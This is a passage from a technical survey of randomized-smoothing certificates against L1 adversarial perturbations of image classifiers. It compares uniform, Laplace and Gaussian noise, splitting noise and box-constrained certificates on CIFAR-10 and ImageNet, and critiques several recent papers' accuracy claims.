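Yang and colleagues also compared networks with the same training accuracy under noise. At an L1 radius of 0.25, uniform noise gave clearly higher certified accuracy than the others, except where training accuracy was very close to 100%. Those exceptions are the networks with the narrowest noise, as the formulas predict. On CIFAR-10 the narrowest level was σ = 0.15, at which certifying this radius requires a vote of 0.98 with uniform noise and about 0.95 with Laplace or Gaussian noise. At the next level, σ = 0.25, uniform noise requires only 0.79, less than either of the others.

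From these comparisons, Yang and colleagues judged that the better certificate accounts for some of the overall gain, but that much more comes from how well the network trains under each noise. They did not quantify either share. The optimality theorem covers only the certificate, so the 20-point gain at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 does not measure how much the Wulff crystal contributes by itself.

### Rotating the images and rotating the noise

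Two further experiments examined why Wide ResNet learned uniform noise more easily. Let W be a fixed rotation of the space of images, as opposed to a turn of the picture by some angle. Each coordinate of Wx generally mixes values from many pixels of x.

In the first experiment, the network received Wx + δ, a rotated image with ordinary noise, and in the second it received x + Wδ, an ordinary image with rotated noise. The L1 certificates no longer apply after rotation, so Yang and colleagues compared only clean accuracy. Uniform noise kept some of its lead with rotated images but none with rotated noise.

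For a generic rotation, the central limit theorem explains the second result. Each coordinate of Wδ is a weighted sum of thousands of independent noise values, so it is close to Gaussian whether δ is uniform, Laplace or Gaussian. The network therefore receives nearly the same noise in all three cases. The rotation preserves the cubic shape of the uniform noise, but the cube's faces no longer line up with the pixel axes. The training advantage therefore depends on the noise being uniform in each separate pixel.

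This may also be why the fully connected network showed no difference. Each unit in its first layer adds up thousands of noisy pixels, and the noise in the sum is again nearly Gaussian unless a few pixels dominate. A convolutional filter sums over only a small patch, so the noise can stay closer to its original distribution.

A network could, for example, exploit this when estimating the brightness of a flat area. Suppose 25 neighbouring pixels have the same true value. Averaging their noisy values leaves an error of 0.20σ, whatever the noise shape. With uniform noise, the midpoint between the largest and smallest values has an error of only 0.09σ, because the noise has hard limits. With Gaussian noise, no unbiased estimate beats the average. Nobody has shown that Wide ResNet does anything like this, and it can't be the full explanation, because the median also beats the average for Laplace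 noise, with an error of about 0.15σ.

Yang and colleagues attributed the training advantage to a "synergy" between the architecture, the images and the noise. In their view, a good noise has to balance its robustness properties against its compatibility with the network and the data. The first experiment supports this explanation, since scrambling the images reduced the lead even though the noise stayed uniform in every coordinate. The advantage might therefore be larger or smaller with other architectures or kinds of data.

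### Tuning the density numerically

*UniCR* separately checks which noise works best, using a numerical search. One experiment varies the exponent β in a density proportional to exp(−|x/α|^β) for each coordinate. The level sets change from cross-polytopes at β = 1 (Laplace) to spheres at β = 2 (Gaussian), and approach cubes as β grows. For each β, *UniCR* trains a fully connected network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, then certifies 1,000 test images using 1,000 noisy copies of each.

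The score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, using the best σ at each radius. This makes it a kind of average certified radius, so higher is better.

| Exponent β | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 score | 2.61 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.26 | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| L2 score | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 2.21 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity score | 0.011 | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.069 |

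For L1, the best exponent was 0.75, and the score fell as the level sets approached cubes. The experiment tested very different conditions from those of Yang and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this. MNIST is easy to classify, so the winning label nearly always got a large share of the votes. The experiment also kept σ at or below 1. At σ = 1, if all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified L1 radius is 3.0 for Laplace noise, 2.5 for Gaussian noise and 1.7 for uniform noise on a cube. The scores follow the same order. The experiment did not try the wider cubes that Yang and colleagues used to certify large radii.

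β = 2.25 scored about 0.4% higher than Gaussian noise for L2 and about 0.1% higher for L-infinity. *UniCR* takes this as evidence that Gaussian noise isn't optimal against either adversary, but differences this small don't mean much when the test covers 1,000 images and each exponent needs its own trained networks.

The estimated radii are also uncertain. For each noise, the method uses a binary search to find how far a perturbation can go in a given direction before the guarantee fails, and searches for the direction where this distance is smallest. If the search misses the worst direction, the reported radius is too large.

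The scores for Gaussian noise suggest that this happened. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the L-infinity radius should be exactly the L2 radius divided by 28. Dividing the L2 score of 2.198 by 28 gives 0.0785, but the reported L-infinity score is 0.0879, which is 12% higher.

A second experiment tuned the noise separately for each image. The base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise at σ = 1. A search adjusted α and β to enlarge each image's estimated radius. The average L1 and L2 radii both rose from 0.95 to 0.98. The average L-infinity radius rose from 0.63 to 0.72 brightness levels (out of 255), a gain of 14%.

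The new exponent is unlikely to explain the L-infinity gain. With 150,000 independent noise coordinates, the certified L-infinity radius follows the Gaussian formula with σ replaced by 1/√I. Here I is the Fisher information of one coordinate, which measures how easily a small shift in its distribution can be detected. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, 1/√I is never larger than σ, and for Laplace noise it is 0.71σ. At the same σ and vote, no other exponent improves on Gaussian noise in this high-dimensional limit. The gain must come from a different noise level, a different vote or errors in the search, and the 12% discrepancy on MNIST is nearly large enough to account for it.

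On CIFAR-10, tuning the noise for each image raised certified accuracy at L1 radius 1.0 to 22%, from 17% with Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues reported 39% for Laplace noise at the same radius, with a different network, more samples and σ up to 1.5 instead of 1.0. The two Laplace baselines differ by 22 points, slightly more than Yang and colleagues gained at that radius by switching to uniform noise. Results from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which noise is better unless the rest of the set-up matches.

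### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers test several noise shapes with the same procedure. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, let the mean and width of the noise vary from pixel to pixel. In their strongest version, a small network computes these values from each image. They report the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

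| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 84 | 82 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 81 | 77 | 72 | 66 | 56 | 47 | 0 |
| Laplace | 75 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 52 | 50 | 46 |

They recommend Laplace noise for L1 because it certifies the largest radii. But the zeros in the table come from their limit on the noise level. The underlying noise has σ = 1, and their settings do not let the small network widen it in any pixel. With 100,000 samples, the largest possible L1 radius is then about 1.7 for uniform noise, 3.8 for Gaussian noise and 6.3 for Laplace noise, and the first two rows drop to zero just past those values. At radii within uniform noise's limit, it beats Laplace noise by 9 to 12 points, in agreement with Yang and colleagues.

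The percentages are not valid certificates for a classifier in use, because an attack on the image can also change the noise chosen for it. Hong and colleagues reply that a certificate always concerns one particular clean input, and their proof keeps that input's noise fixed. But a deployed classifier receives only the perturbed image and has to base the noise on that.

In an extreme case, the small network could recognise the object and shift the whole image by an amount that encodes its class. The base classifier can then identify the class from the shift, even through heavy noise, so its vote will be close to 1 and the certificate will be large, although a tiny perturbation might fool the small network and change the shift. Hong and colleagues observe that their network learned large shifts to compensate for wide noise. Their versions with one fixed noise pattern for all images avoid this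 problem. However, in their tests with Gaussian noise and an L2 adversary, those versions improved certified accuracy only slightly at a given radius, and one of them lowered it on CIFAR-10.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* also compares uniform and Laplace noise. Its method greatly reduces computation by replacing the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculating how the noise spreads through it. Uniform noise gave higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise at all six L1 radii compared, by 1.8 to 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 4.4 points on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues also found that uniform noise did better, but by much larger margins. Because the method relies on a linear approximation, its absolute accuracies are hard to compare with those from ordinary sampling.

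Many newer systems put a denoiser in front of the classifier, which might change how much the noise shape affects the vote. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports gains for L2 perturbations, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* also works with L2 perturbations and Gaussian noise, so these results do not test the cube's advantage for L1.

Standard diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, and Yang and colleagues found that networks did best on the noise they were trained with. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* shows that errors in a diffusion denoiser's estimate of the added noise change the images that reach the classifier and lower its accuracy. A fair L1 comparison would therefore need one denoiser trained on uniform noise and another on Laplace noise, both over the same range of σ.

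## L1 certificates that improve on independent uniform noise

Uniform noise on a cube gave the best published L1 certificates for about a year. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) then certified more CIFAR-10 images at every radius they reported. Their method replaces each pixel value with a coarse summary instead of adding noise, and needs no random sampling. Voracek and Hein (2023) enlarged the certificates of existing classifiers by excluding attacks that produce invalid pixel values.

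### Hiding a value behind a random threshold

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and λ is at least 1/2. *Splitting noise* treats each coordinate as follows:

1. Draw a threshold s uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s is below 1, it cuts the range into two pieces. Replace the pixel value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it, which is s/2 if the value is at most s and (1 + s)/2 if it is larger.
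3. If s is 1 or more, it cuts nothing. Replace the pixel value with 1/2, the midpoint of the whole range.

The base classifier receives only the midpoints. A midpoint of 0.35, for instance, means the threshold was 0.7 and the pixel value was at most 0.7.

Now let an adversary raise one pixel from 0.30 to 0.40, with λ = 1.

| Threshold | Midpoint for 0.30 | Midpoint for 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
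| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| 0.70 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 1.40 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The change is visible only if the threshold falls between 0.30 and 0.40. The threshold is uniform on an interval of length 2, so this happens with probability 0.05. In general, moving coordinate i by vᵢ changes its midpoint with probability |vᵢ|/(2λ).

For a whole image, the probability that at least one midpoint changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is ‖v‖₁/(2λ). In every other case, the base classifier receives exactly the same input as before and returns the same label. The vote for any class therefore changes by at most

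‖v‖₁/(2λ).

This is a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how fast a function can change. It implies that the correct class keeps its majority as long as ‖v‖₁ is below 2λ(ρ − 1/2), the same certificate as for uniform noise on a cube of half-width λ. Levine and Feizi therefore label their noise levels with σ = λ/√3, as for the cube.

If λ is below 1/2, more thresholds follow the first at intervals of 2λ. With λ = 0.2 and a first threshold at 0.1, the others are at 0.5 and 0.9. Two values less than 2λ apart still have a threshold between them with probability |vᵢ|/(2λ), so the bound stays the same.

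### One random number for the whole image

The proof bounds the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). This bound holds however the events depend on one another, so the thresholds for different pixels may be related in any way, as long as each threshold is uniform on its own.

Additive noise does not have this freedom. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels and λ = 1/2. They add the same uniform random number to both pixels, and the base classifier returns class A whenever the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels in the difference, so the image (0.8, 0.2) always gets class A and the image (0.6, 0.4) never does. The vote for A therefore drops from 1 to 0 over an L1 distance of 0.4. This can happen because the noise lies on a diagonal line segment, and after almost any shift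 the segment no longer overlaps the original.

If splitting noise uses one shared threshold for the same pair of images, the threshold separates their first values when it falls between 0.6 and 0.8, and their second values when it falls between 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier therefore receives different inputs for the two images with probability 0.4, the maximum the bound allows.

Levine and Feizi use this freedom to reduce the randomness to one number. When they train the classifier, they give each pixel a fixed pseudorandom offset. At test time, they add one random number to all the offsets to get the thresholds. Any sum above 2λ wraps around to the start of the interval, so each threshold is still uniform.

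The offsets matter because a shared threshold can erase the whole image. At σ = 3.5, 2λ is about 12.1, so in 92% of runs a shared threshold would land above 1 and turn every value grey. Those runs would all return the same label, whatever the image showed. With different offsets, each run greys out a different 92% of the image and leaves coarse information about roughly 250 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

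### What quantized pixels add

Ordinary image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, 0, 1/255, …, 1. Levine and Feizi place the thresholds halfway between neighbouring levels. The number of possible thresholds between two pixel values is then exactly 255 times their difference, so the Lipschitz bound holds without rounding error.

The shared random number now has only 2λ·255 possible values. Running the base classifier once for each value and counting the labels gives the exact votes. At σ = 3.5 this takes 3,091 runs. If every pixel had its own independent threshold, an exact count would take 3,091 to the power 3,072 runs.

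On CIFAR-10 at this noise level, the exact count took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples. It also removes the 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate that comes with sampling. Levine and Feizi describe the method as the first deterministic smoothing certificate against norm-bounded attacks that works with any base classifier and doesn't require computation that grows exponentially with the dimension. The certificate covers only perturbed images that are quantized, but an adversary must quantize the image anyway to save it as an ordinary image file.

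Quantized input also helps with rounding errors. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that these errors can produce false certificates for CIFAR-10. The proofs for additive noise assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the sum of pixel and noise, and the rounded result can retain information about the original pixel. Voracek and Hein propose a sound procedure that is essentially as fast as the usual one when the input is quantized. Its certificates were very similar to the usual ones on the classifiers they tested, so the flaw does not seem to have distorted published accuracies much. With splitting noise, the network receives identical bits from two images that no threshold separates.

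Exact counts have another advantage, because they include the votes for all the classes. Let p₁ be the winner's share of the vote and p₂ the runner-up's. A perturbation can lower the first and raise the second by at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ) each, so the certified radius is

λ·(p₁ − p₂).

If three classes get 80%, 10% and 10% of the vote, this formula gives a radius of 0.7λ, while grouping the two losing classes together gives only 0.6λ. A winner with 45% against a runner-up with 25% gets a radius of 0.2λ, even without a majority. The same formula holds for uniform noise on a cube, but sampling would then require a separate statistical bound for the runner-up.

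The votes are exact, but the certified radius may still be smaller than the true one. Levine and Feizi point out an extreme case with λ > 1 and one threshold for all pixels. The all-grey image then accounts for so many votes that no perturbation of any size can overturn the result if the winner's share exceeds 1/2 + 1/(2λ), yet the formula still gives a finite radius.

### Certified accuracy compared with uniform noise

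Levine and Feizi retrained the uniform-noise classifiers of Yang and colleagues and used the same procedure to train classifiers with splitting noise, all with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They used the same 15 levels for both noises, up to σ = 3.5, so this comparison is fairer at large radii than the earlier one with Laplace noise. The table gives the best certified accuracy (%) over all levels for splitting noise with a shared random number.

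| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70.5 | 58.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Uniform with stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Splitting | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Splitting with stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

With plain training, splitting noise raised certified accuracy over uniform noise by 1.7 points at radius 0.5, 4.6 at radius 1 and 16.5 at radius 4, where it nearly doubled the accuracy. Stability training narrowed the gap because it helped uniform noise much more. With the better training method for each noise, the gap at radius 4 was 9.3 points. Repeating the plain training with two other sets of pseudorandom offsets changed the best accuracies by at most 0.65 points.

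On ImageNet they certified 500 images with a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Splitting noise did better in every setting they tried, with and without stability training, though stability training seemed to lower its accuracy on unperturbed images when the noise was high.

### The same information in a simpler form

To see where the gain comes from, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with an independent threshold for every pixel, and certified it by sampling, as for uniform noise. This version has a close relationship to the cube. Take a pixel with uniform noise, z = x + δ, and apply a fixed rule:

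- If z is below 1 − λ, replace it with (z + λ)/2.
- If z is between 1 − λ and λ, replace it with 1/2.
- If z is above λ, replace it with (z − λ + 1)/2.

The result has exactly the same distribution as splitting noise. The rule discards no useful information, because the first and third lines are reversible and a noisy value in the middle range is equally likely whatever the original pixel was. Independent splitting noise is therefore uniform noise on a cube, followed by a preprocessing step before the network.

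Uniform noise gives the network more to learn than splitting noise does. At σ = 3.5, uniform noise turns 92% of the pixel values into meaningless numbers between −5.1 and 6.1 that the network must learn to ignore. Splitting noise marks all those pixels with the same grey. At this noise level, the plainly trained network with splitting noise and a shared random number classified 65% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 53% for uniform noise.

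At high noise levels, most of the gain in certified accuracy came from this simpler form, since it already appeared with independent thresholds. A network could in principle learn the three-line rule by itself, and Levine and Feizi tried to help it by putting a trained denoiser in front of the classifier. They trained the denoiser in three ways, but uniform noise still did worse than independent splitting noise at σ = 2.0 and above.

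At intermediate noise levels, the independent version did about as well as uniform noise, and only the version with a shared random number did better. Levine and Feizi attribute this improvement to the exact count. Sampling error seems too small to explain much of it, since with 100,000 samples a true vote of 0.80 gives a lower bound of about 0.796, which reduces the radius by only about 1%. The runner-up formula probably contributes more. Training may also be easier, because at σ = 1 a shared random number produces only 883 different noise patterns. At the lowest level, σ = 0.15, the three methods performed almost equally, and with stability training uniform noise was slightly ahead.

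### Keeping the adversary inside the pixel range

Against uniform noise, the best L1 attack puts the whole perturbation budget on one coordinate. But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than 1. For radii above 1, the standard certificate therefore guards against an attack that would produce an invalid image, which is easy to detect. In *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein use the limits on pixel values to derive new certificates. They report significant gains in L1 robustness.

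For uniform noise, the exposed-volume formula shows how large the gain can be. Shifting a cube of half-width λ by v leaves a share ∏(1 − |vᵢ|/(2λ)) of it in place, where the product runs over all coordinates. Each coordinate can move by at most 1, and the product is smallest when the adversary moves as few coordinates as possible, each by the full amount. For a whole-number radius r, the correct class therefore keeps its majority if

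1 − (1 − 1/(2λ))^r < ρ − 1/2.

Without the box, the left side would be r/(2λ). The next table gives the vote that each certificate needs at σ = 2.5.

| L1 radius | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard certificate | 0.615 | 0.731 | 0.846 | 0.962 | impossible |
| With the box | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.808 | 0.888 | 0.959 |

The box makes no difference at radius 1, because an adversary can turn one black pixel white. The benefit grows with the radius because several smaller shifts in different directions expose regions that partly overlap. If an image has no pixels near black or white, the certificate can improve further, since a mid-grey pixel can move by only 0.5. But for uniform noise, a certificate based on ρ and the box can exceed the standard radius by at most 39%, the limit for a unanimous vote and very wide noise.

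Levine and Feizi's results for uniform noise with stability training allow an estimate of the effect on certified accuracy. Their σ = 2.5 classifier certified 33.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 3.5 and 27.1% at radius 4. The standard certificate requires a vote of 0.904 at radius 3.5, while 0.888 is enough at radius 4 with the box. The same classifier therefore certifies at least 33.8% of images at radius 4 when the box is taken into account. This gain of at least 6.7 points requires no retraining and closes most of the gap to splitting noise.

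The gain also applies to splitting noise with independent thresholds, which is uniform noise with preprocessing. It mostly disappears if the thresholds share one random number. Each pixel the adversary moves then changes the classifier's input for one range of that number's values. Among thousands of pixels, the adversary can choose a few whose ranges do not overlap. The probability that the input changes is then the sum of the probabilities for each pixel, so the original Lipschitz bound is nearly exact.

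### The highest published figures

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the highest recent L1 certified accuracies. With uniform noise, a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 reaches 85.0% at radius 1 and 81.0% at radius 3, and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet reaches 66.3% and 49.9% at the same radii. Both networks were trained without noise.

These figures are not reliable as certificates, because the method estimates the votes with a linear approximation instead of counting them. In the paper's L2 experiments on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing of a network trained without noise was correct and certified at radius zero for 8.4% of images, while the new method reported 85.4%. The two figures would be close if the linear approximation described the real votes accurately.

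If one instead treats the approximation itself as the classifier, the smoothing proof no longer applies. The proof needs a base classifier that stays fixed while the input changes, but here an attack also changes the slope used to build the approximation. The paper's error bound covers a later step, which replaces one probability distribution with another, but not the linear approximation of the network. The high L1 accuracies that Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 have a related flaw, because their noise depends on the input.

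Methods designed for L2 also provide L1 certificates, since a perturbation's L2 norm never exceeds its L1 norm. *SPLITZ* (2024), which limits the sensitivity of the first part of a network and smooths the second, certifies 43.2% of CIFAR-10 images at L2 radius 1.0, while splitting noise certifies 63.1% at L1 radius 1.0. On ImageNet, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) adapts an existing classifier to the output of a denoiser and certifies 39.4% at L2 radius 2.0. Uniform noise with stability training had already reached 48% at L1 radius 2.0 in 2020. An L2 certificate protects against many more perturbations than an L1 certificate of the same radius, so lower figures are expected, but these two results do not improve on those of the specialised L1 methods.

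Among L1 certificates with a complete proof, splitting noise with a Wide ResNet therefore still appears to give the best CIFAR-10 results at radii up to 1. At larger radii, the box certificates could match or exceed its results, especially when combined with independent splitting noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares its L1 results only with methods from 2020 and earlier, so it does not establish the overall ranking.

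### Why the optimality theorem still holds

The theorem ranks additive noises by their growth rate Φ. It also applies to independent splitting noise, because one can treat the preprocessing rule as part of the base classifier. The noise is then still uniform on a cube, with the same Φ. Splitting improves only the vote, which is an input to the theorem.

The theorem assumes additive noise, so it does not apply when the thresholds share a random number. For λ = 1/2, Levine and Feizi prove that splitting noise matches an additive noise only if all the thresholds are independent. Sharing the number still does not make the worst-case vote change more slowly than it does with the cube. No matter how the thresholds depend on one another, some base classifier has a vote that changes at the full rate of 1/(2λ), which is the Φ of a cube with half-width λ. The theorem also assumes that the certificate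 uses only ρ, which is not true of the runner-up formula.

Under box constraints, the adversary cannot use every perturbation in the L1 ball. Φ stays the same, because a very small move along an axis always fits inside the box in at least one direction. The improvement comes entirely from large perturbations, for which the growth rate at the start of the shift gives only an upper limit.

Levine and Feizi leave open whether splitting noise can help against other norms. Their proof suits L1 because it adds up a probability for each pixel, just as the L1 norm adds up the change in each pixel. Under the same bound, an L-infinity adversary who moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by r could change the vote by as much as 3,072·r/(2λ).
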